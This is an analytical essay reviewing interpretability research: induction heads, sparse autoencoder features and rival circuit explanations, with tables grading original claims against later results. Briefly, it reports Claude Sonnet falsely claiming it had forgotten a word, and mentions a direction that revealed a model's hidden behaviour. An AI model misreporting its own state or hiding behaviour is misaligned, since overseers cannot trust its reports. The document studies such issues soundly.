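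The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A model can copy "Foo" or "Bar" from the prompt, but it has to get "Cairo" from elsewhere. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also used artificial token sequences that models could learn only from the context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and left a model with 3 billion only somewhat better than chance.

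Evidence from the largest model is correlational. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested OPT-66B on 14 tasks and could remove about 70% of its attention heads with little loss of accuracy. The heads that mattered most for the tasks overlapped with the induction heads. They took this as support for Olsson and colleagues, though they explicitly did not claim that one caused the other. Yin and Steinhardt's results raise the possibility that some of these heads matter because they also act as function vector heads.

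### Training a model to copy less

Induction heads might still be necessary for few-shot learning to develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at about training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, but no function vector heads had turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that models learn the simpler induction mechanism first, and that it helps them learn the function vector mechanism.

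In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sudden appearance of induction heads is necessary for in-context learning. They trained one billion-parameter model in the usual way and another without any training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying. Those tokens made up 31.7% of the text. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

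The second model could still do few-shot tasks that call for a new answer. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed those examples, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models learned to do these tasks at about the same time in training.

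A model evidently doesn't need the sudden appearance of strong induction heads to learn these tasks. It might still need a few weak ones, since the second model kept some. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind. Two further runs and a larger pair of models did give similar results.

The same experiment supports the original claim about loss. The ordinary model's in-context learning score jumped, as Olsson and colleagues had observed, and the second model's did not. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared. The jump therefore mainly reflects copying, which is what induction heads do, and is poor evidence of wider abilities.

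*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training as the researchers duplicated its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss.

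Kapl and colleagues also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at each position in a text. Ablating function vector heads raised it by a similar amount over most of the text, so much of the effect cancels out when one subtracts late loss from early loss. The increase from ablating induction heads grew with position, but in the ordinary model it never became as large as the increase from ablating function vector heads. Induction heads can therefore contribute more to the drop in loss over a text while mattering less for the model's predictions overall.

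### Did the claim fail, or did readers stretch it?

Yin and Steinhardt present their findings as a challenge to the prevailing view that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning, and cite Olsson and colleagues as one source of that view. But Olsson and colleagues set few-shot learning aside and made their main claim about loss. Yin and Steinhardt recognise that this difference in measures explains much of the apparent contradiction. They also describe the original work as a study of models with one to three layers. Olsson and colleagues studied models with up to 40 layers, but ran their ablations only on small models.

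*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the original result without that limit on model size, saying that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning".

Olsson and colleagues made this misreading easier. They knew that few-shot learning attracted more attention, but they also called what their own score measured "in-context learning" and wrote that, on average, the score correlated with performance on specific tasks. They should have doubted this, because after the jump the score was nearly the same in every model, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so a score that barely changes with size can't be a good measure of it. They reported the constant score as an unexplained curiosity.

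More recent descriptions can be closer to the original evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, limits the causal claim to the attention-only model and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

Readers did extend the claim beyond its original scope, and the broader version failed for many tasks. The original claim has not failed, but its boldest part, about how much of in-context learning induction heads produce in large models, remains unproven. These later studies compared the effects of ablating different heads, and none measured that share.

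### Grades and outcomes

| Claim | Original grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning in small attention-only models | Strong, causal | Held |
| They contribute most of it in these models | Strong, causal | Untested: Redwood measured loss only on selected tokens |
| They contribute some in small models with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Narrowed: clear effects in some models, weak or none in others |
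| They contribute most of it in these models | Medium, causal | Untested directly, but doubtful in the models where ablation had little effect |
| They contribute some in large models | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Held: ablations show an effect in models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| They contribute most of it in large models | Medium, correlational | Untested: the share is unknown, and their lead over function vector heads shrinks with size |
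| The simple two-head account describes how they work in small models | No separate grade | Narrowed: it recovers 35%, and refined accounts up to 91% |
| They explain few-shot learning in large models | No general claim; a few examples graded as showing plausibility | Narrowed, mainly to tasks that copying can solve |

Only three of the six graded claims have been settled, and two of those held. Exactly two of three would hold 24% of the time if each claim had a 90% chance of holding, and 43% of the time if each had a 60% chance, so the record is compatible with either reading of the grades. These percentages also assume that the claims are independent, which they are not, since they rest on overlapping models and measurements.

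The order of the grades is not very informative either. Olsson and colleagues never graded "most" above "some", but consistency alone requires this, because heads that contribute most of something must contribute some of it. The comparison between small models with MLP layers and large models is more interesting. The researchers were more confident that induction heads contributed in the small models, but later ablations have supported that claim more clearly in the large ones.

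## Sparse autoencoder features, re-tested

Critics of the indirect object identification circuit could test its 26 attention heads one at a time, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce millions of features, too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore support claims about the full set of features with a few detailed examples, a random sample or scores from a language model. Two Anthropic papers did much to popularize the method. Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

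### The training objective

An SAE takes the activations x from one place in a model and tries to rebuild them from a few features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ(x), which is zero when the feature is inactive and positive otherwise. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the average of this loss over many tokens:

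Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long. A newer design, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token.

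Nothing in this formula refers to meaning, so it can favour features other than the concepts the model uses, which researchers hope to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. To reconstruct a blue square, an SAE can activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also activate a single "blue square" feature, which points diagonally between them, at strength √2. This gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE with room for all nine combinations will therefore have a lower loss if it learns those than if it learns the six basic concepts.

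### How researchers name and test features

A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers often score the description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, then comparing the predictions with the real activations.

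A feature is specific if its concept is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active whenever its concept is present. A feature can be specific without being sensitive. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature that is active only on the bridge's full name would miss "the famous red bridge in San Francisco".

Specificity and sensitivity concern what activates a feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers steer the model by clamping the feature (holding its activation at an unusually high or low value) and check whether the output changes as the feature's name suggests.

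### What the two papers claimed

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Their most important claim, they wrote, was that these features are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", meaning that each is closer to responding to a single concept. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active.

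They said they had picked this example and three others because these were easy to analyse. For a fairer comparison, one author scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and they considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. They had excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because these were never or almost never active. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and reported in a comment published with the paper that the core results seemed to replicate. But more than half of his features were very rarely active and nearly identical to one another, and he could not interpret them.

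As Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, features split into more specific ones. For example, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three. The paper's boldest idea was their conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. But they also wrote that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed idea.

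Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their first listed key result was the sentence Casper criticised, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". A random sample of 100 features was easier to interpret than 100 neurons, according to scores from another Claude model. Their most memorable evidence came from steering. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in computer code. Clamping it high made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it low on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the error.

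They called these results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched how the model used the features. Clamping shows that a feature can cause the behaviour. But activations of five or ten times the normal maximum never occur in ordinary use, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what the feature normally does.

Their limitations section has eight headings. They said they could not evaluate the features properly, and they thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. They were "pretty persuaded" that the underlying theory was useful, but added that "it still isn't that tested".

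### Different dictionaries for the same model

If a model has one true set of features, a larger dictionary should only add detail to a smaller one, and two training runs should give roughly the same result. Leask and colleagues tested the first prediction on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction. Features with new information improved the reconstruction, while features that duplicated existing ones made it worse because it then included the same information twice.

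This depended mostly on how closely the feature's direction matched any direction in the smaller dictionary. Features whose highest cosine similarity was below 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) tended to be new. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, or 43%, had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where this phrase occurred.

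The missing features show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but Templeton and colleagues had said that even their largest dictionary was incomplete. A second experiment is stronger evidence against the conjecture about true features. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary to see if those directions were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features in dictionaries of a similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

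So the larger dictionary did contain combinations like "blue square". The breakdown was only partial, because the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and indivisible set of features. They recommended trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They did not test dictionaries as large as the ones for Sonnet.

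Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second prediction. They trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder directions and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

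Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions, so another run won't necessarily find a feature just because it makes sense. The starting numbers can also affect comparisons between layers. At about the same time, another team used a public collection of SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team behind the collection that all its SAEs had started from the same random numbers, so the team's success probably depended on that.

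Their 30% does not carry over directly to Anthropic's papers. It comes from a TopK SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the older penalty, which both Anthropic teams had used. Earlier studies of SAEs trained with that penalty on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared, although in smaller dictionaries. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were approaching a true set of features.

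Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison between two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar feature from the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They saw this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but suggested that the weaker matches might reflect different ways of splitting the same features.

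A newer study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), partly supports that suggestion. The researchers estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, across several models, layers and types of SAE. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature usually made little difference, and most unstable features responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they were not just noise, because groups of them covered the same region of the model's activations in every run, although each run divided that region differently.

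This supports part of the original picture, because a researcher can expect the most important features to recur. Claims about rare features, however, need more evidence. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) mentions another remedy, a training penalty that makes runs agree more often and steering more reliable. Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the model's own, since a training method could produce the same wrong features every time.

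### Names that fit only some of the time

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early critique of the Sonnet results, praises the research but argues that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, because most of the time that feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weak activations were less specific and included other landmarks and monuments, but they thought this mattered little because strong activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is a reasonable defence for steering, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the feature as a detector and has to decide what a weak activation means.

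They had measured sensitivity much less thoroughly. They wrote that it was difficult to quantify, checked that the bridge feature was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and left the rest to future work.

Later work found two ways sensitivity can fail. The first is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. As Paulo and Belrose summarise it, a dictionary might contain a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion", and the specific feature can prevent the general one from being active on "lion". This could happen because of the sparsity penalty in the training objective. If the "lion" direction already includes the information about the first letter, activating the general feature as well would only add to the penalty. The general feature would then look perfectly specific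 in a list of its top examples, but nobody would guess its exceptions from its name.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features in TopK SAEs can look interpretable on their top examples but become inactive when someone rephrases the text without changing its meaning. Since only k features can be active at once, a small change can push a feature just below the cutoff. This happened mainly to rare features, and the researchers could predict it from how close a feature was to the cutoff. They also developed a training method that addresses the problem, and they recommend reporting reliability alongside the number of features because one can get worse while the other improves.

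Automated scores might not reveal any of this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had some parts frozen at random values and only the rest trained, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the features were fixed random vectors. In another, chance determined which texts activated each feature. If the usual scores identify real features, fully trained SAEs should score far better than these. But a "soft-frozen" version explained as much of the variance as a fully trained SAE with the older design, and only 6% less than a fully trained SAE of its own type. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that the random versions also matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability scores, on probing with a few features and on editing the model's behaviour.

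Bricken and colleagues had run a different control, training an SAE on their language model after shuffling its weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggests that interpretable features depend on what the language model has learned. It does not show that they depend on what the SAE has learned, which the newer experiment calls into question. The trained features may still be better than random ones in ways the scores don't measure. But if a partly random dictionary can get the same score, the score is little evidence that a particular dictionary is right.

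### Repeating the experiments on an open model

Outside researchers could not repeat the Sonnet experiments because Anthropic has not released the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) approximated them using Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the feature descriptions.

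The re-test reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger the closer a sentence came to the subject. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when it wasn't steered, but wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Three other, more abstract features, for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists, also behaved as their labels suggested.

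Other features also responded to text outside their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently stood for the letters "coff". A middle-layer feature named after Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also responded to exposure in photography.

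In these cases the feature existed and affected the output, but its description was wrong. A better description might have corrected the error, but a detector for "coff" is not the sort of human concept researchers hoped to find.

The descriptions were also unreliable for telling similarly named features apart. Five features in layer 18 had descriptions involving coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each description and measured how active all five features were on them. Only two of the five were the most active on their own list, when one would be expected by chance. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. A feature for climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

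Steering was also hard to control. With a tennis feature at a low setting, the model changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. It mentioned tennis only at twice that setting. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and did not estimate how often feature names fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use the method where safety depends on it. That is fair, but it doesn't show how reliable the features in Sonnet were, since the model, the dictionaries and the naming method were all different. The replication is better evidence about what the headline sentence from 2024 can mean. Ronge and colleagues found some interpretable features in another model too, but they also found that a feature's description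 can't always be trusted.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A feature could be badly named and depend on chance and still be useful. Templeton and colleagues compared several of their features with directions made by a simpler method, subtracting the model's activations on a few examples without a concept from its activations on a few with it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with the directions failed where steering with the SAE feature had worked. They added that "it remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice".

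Larger comparisons have mostly favoured the simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* summarises three of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when examples were few, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. One might have expected a ready-made list of concepts to help in these conditions. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, SAE features did worse than prompting the model and worse than steering with the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

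The third came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers had released a large collection of SAEs. They found similar problems on a safety-related probing task, and in March 2025 they decided to make SAEs a lower priority. Their decision is informative because they had invested heavily in the method and had reason to want it to succeed. But they were deciding how to spend research time, and SAE features could be real even if they aren't the best tool for a task.

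Defenders have since found that some of the poor results came from choosing the wrong features. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes research that distinguishes input features, which detect a pattern, from output features, which influence what the model writes. Steering works best with features that strongly affect the output. A feature that is active on texts about coffee may do little to make the model write about coffee, so someone who picks it by its label will conclude that steering doesn't work.

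*Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested a new way of labelling SAE features on the AxBench comparison. With the new labels, SAEs did far better than AxBench had reported, and about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. The researchers conclude that SAEs can live up to the original hype "to an extent", though they are no panacea. Prompting had also beaten SAEs on AxBench, and matching LoRA does not show that SAEs match prompting. The improvement suggests that AxBench evidently measured the quality of the labels as well as the features.

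This defence of practical use weakens the claims about meaning. Templeton and colleagues had been encouraged that names based only on what activates a feature also predicted what it does. If researchers get much better results by labelling features differently, such names must often fail to predict what features do.

Some of the evidence on detection also favours SAEs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* cites a study in which SAE features, recorded only as active or inactive, detected toxic text better than the model's raw activations did, because the features transferred better to new data. The advantage may depend on the task, and nobody has yet explained which tasks favour SAEs.

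A more modest use of SAEs is to generate hypotheses. Unlike a probe, which can only find a concept someone already had in mind, an SAE may turn up something unexpected. Bricken and colleagues expected one feature for base64 but saw three, so they investigated. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that turn into ordinary text when decoded, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

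Similarly, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it said that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before its answer. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget. Without seeing this feature, they might never have thought to test for internal conflict. But clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer, so the experiment does not show that a conflict caused the original false claim.

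An SAE can be less reliable and still be useful for generating hypotheses. If another training run would have produced different features, the researcher misses some leads but can still test the ones they have by other means. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the limits of this argument, since the direction that revealed the model's hidden behaviour came from one pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. This also conflicts with the 2024 comparison, in which directions from a few examples mostly failed.

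### Which failures the authors had foreseen

The two Anthropic papers mention most of these problems. Templeton and colleagues said that their dictionaries were incomplete, that they had not properly measured sensitivity and that the practical advantage was unproven. Bricken and colleagues suggested that their penalty might be "pushing the model too far towards sparsity", so that the SAE combined concepts the model kept separate, as Leask and colleagues later found in GPT-2. But Bricken and colleagues thought it more likely that the model itself used such combinations to some extent.

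The dependence on random starting points is the clearest exception. Bricken and colleagues reported "substantial universality" and treated it as evidence that features are real. Their measurement may well have been right, because they were comparing small dictionaries of the older design, which overlap more, but their expectation about larger dictionaries fared badly.

Templeton and colleagues also warned of two ways their methods could mislead them, but did not say how likely either was. The SAE might group concepts in a messy way, or a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest. They wrote that they had "not seen evidence" of either. Other researchers have since found both in open models. A reader in 2024 could not have told from the paper whether Templeton and colleagues put the chance of such problems at 10% or 60%. They listed limitations under eight headings, so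 they were bound to mention much of what later went wrong, and they deserve less credit for this than they would for a forecast.

The researchers' stated confidence roughly matches how well their claims have held up. Their claims that interpretable features exist and can steer a model, which they stated without hedging and backed with experiments, have held up best. Their claim about true features, which they labelled a conjecture, has held up worst. They were overconfident mainly when they used well-chosen examples to give features names that readers would take at face value.

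| Claim | Claim level | Stated strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features in a small model are easier to interpret than neurons | Existence | Flat, with blind scoring | Held in a second one-layer model |
| SAEs find interpretable features in large models | Existence | Flat, as a headline | Held for some features; the share that deserve their names is unknown |
| Steering a feature changes the output as its name suggests | Effect on tested inputs | Flat; "remarkably effective" | Narrowed: it depends on the feature, layer and strength |
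| The dictionary contains all of the model's features | Completeness | Explicitly denied | Nothing to score; later work agreed that features were missing |
| Similar features appear in separately trained models | Generality | Flat for small models | Narrowed: the most important features tend to recur, and many others do not |
| A large enough dictionary would reveal the true features | Uniqueness | Conjecture, with doubts | Untested at unlimited size, but larger dictionaries combine concepts and agree less between runs |
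| A feature's name describes what it responds to | Meaning | Flat for chosen examples; hedged for weak activations and sensitivity | Narrowed: some names fit well, but others miss exceptions or describe the wrong thing |
| SAE features work better than directions from a few examples | Practical use | Hedged; a few case studies | Narrowed: simpler methods usually win, though better labels close part of the gap in steering |

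## Can one mechanism be singled out?

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and circuits raise a similar problem. Even when every measurement in a paper is right, its authors can be overconfident about "the" mechanism if a different one would have produced the same measurements. Researchers have found this problem even in networks small enough to check on every possible input.

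### Three accounts of one network

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set that combines in this way a group. Several teams have trained small networks to take two of these rearrangements and output the result of doing both. The networks have a single hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs.

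Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network multiplies matrices. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, which gives the right answer the highest score.

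The researchers had four kinds of evidence. Two patterns predicted by the account explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of entries from two sets of such matrices. The researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer's activity. Ablating the parts that should matter destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did not reduce performance and often improved it. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn for this task.

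Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task, said that they had "completely" reverse engineered it, and described a different algorithm. In their account, neurons track single objects. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, so that object 1 ends up in place 5. A neuron can detect such cases by giving each input a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, chosen so that the two numbers cancel only if object 1 ends up in place 5. If they don't cancel, the neuron is active, and the network can rule out every answer that puts object 1 in place 5. Neurons for all 25 pairings of objects and places together rule out every answer except the right one. The rearrangements that move object 1 to a given place form a set called a coset.

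Stander and colleagues tested this account with causal experiments. They also wrote that, even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found a structure that both teams had missed (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). (This is a different Wu from the one who disputed the "interpretability illusion".) With four objects, the structure can be pictured as a tetrahedron with one object at each corner. Every rearrangement of the objects is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. A matrix can describe each of these, which is why Chughtai and colleagues found matrix entries in the weights. Each neuron responds to where particular corners go, and many rearrangements send a corner to the same place, which is why Stander and colleagues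 found neurons that treat a whole coset alike. With five objects, the network can use five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles a pair of points, and the sum over all 25 pairs is largest for the right answer.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit their description if and only if they fit both of the earlier ones. Their main advance was explaining how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left open much about which numbers the neurons use. Wu and colleagues also explained why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, a puzzle from the 2023 work. The common set needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one needs 100.

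The causal experiments could not have settled the dispute, because their results would have looked much the same if the coset account had been false. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments, this time on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and so the group has no suitable cosets. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. For example, exchanging the weights for the two inputs cut accuracy to about 4%, compared with 1% in the original experiment.

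Wu and colleagues instead tested whether each explanation was good enough to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every input. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates how much higher that network scores right answers than wrong ones and the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. The guarantee is still true when the explanation is bad, but it is weak.

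The researchers trained 100 networks on the task with five objects. Using their own account, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Using the coset account, they could prove only a 0% minimum accuracy for every network. They also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, since it doesn't explain the hidden layer's central step.

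They warned against reading 0% as a refutation, because the program uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified. Their own explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these networks did not fit it. They therefore claim to understand only about half.

The neurons had the properties that both earlier teams reported, but both teams were overconfident that their explanations were complete. They disagreed only about the algorithm. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes their conclusions as contradictory and asks how anyone making a safety decision could have known which to trust. A reader in 2023 would have done best to believe both sets of measurements and doubt that either algorithm was a complete explanation.

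### How many explanations can fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many rival explanations a network can have. It uses a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, such as by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

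The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these sub-networks as logical steps such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with a sub-network's activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping their activity between inputs had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

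As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

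These counts overstate the disagreement. Two circuits can count as rivals even if they differ by only one connection, so many of the 45,000 explanations must be nearly the same. Larger networks also contain more sub-networks, so the total would grow even if the number of important differences did not. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be less severe in language models, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear. The experiment shows that a circuit can pass the field's standard tests perfectly without being unique. More than one circuit remained even when the simplest was preferred.

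### Circuits that change with the method

Sometimes two circuits differ because they are answers to different questions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* demonstrates this with Tracr, software that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the mechanism in advance. One program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". In the resulting transformer, a connection carries the position of each character to an attention head, and these positions don't depend on what the characters are.

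A circuit that includes this connection and one that leaves it out can both be correct, each for the ablation that defines it. Patching the connection with activity from another text changes nothing, so a researcher who uses that ablation would leave it out. But if the researcher sets it to zero, the head can no longer track the positions and the program fails, so the connection has to be included.

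A good method can look bad if its results are compared with a circuit defined by a different intervention. An earlier team tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on patching, but compared their results with the circuit defined by setting activations to zero. The algorithms appeared to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work with connections instead of whole components, then compared all three with the circuit defined by patching, and each recovered it perfectly.

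Authors can remove this ambiguity by saying which ablation they used, but noise in the data is harder to deal with. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied a family of algorithms that estimate each connection's effect on every prompt, average the estimates, and build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections. They applied these algorithms to GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, on three tasks that included indirect object identification. To see how much the circuits depended on the choice of prompts, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a new dataset and others not at all.

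The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found on resampled datasets had an average overlap of 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Generating new prompts or paraphrasing the old ones changed the circuits less, with overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80. This is surprising, because rewording a prompt seems like a bigger change than repeating it. Part of the reason may be that the resampled datasets contain fewer distinct prompts.

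Changing the algorithm's settings could have a far larger effect. On a task of completing a date with a later year, one version of the algorithm found a circuit of 28 connections in a Llama model and another found a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. Some pairs of circuits for indirect object identification overlapped just as little, but their answers differed from the model's on roughly 70% of prompts or more, so they are better described as failed explanations than as rival ones.

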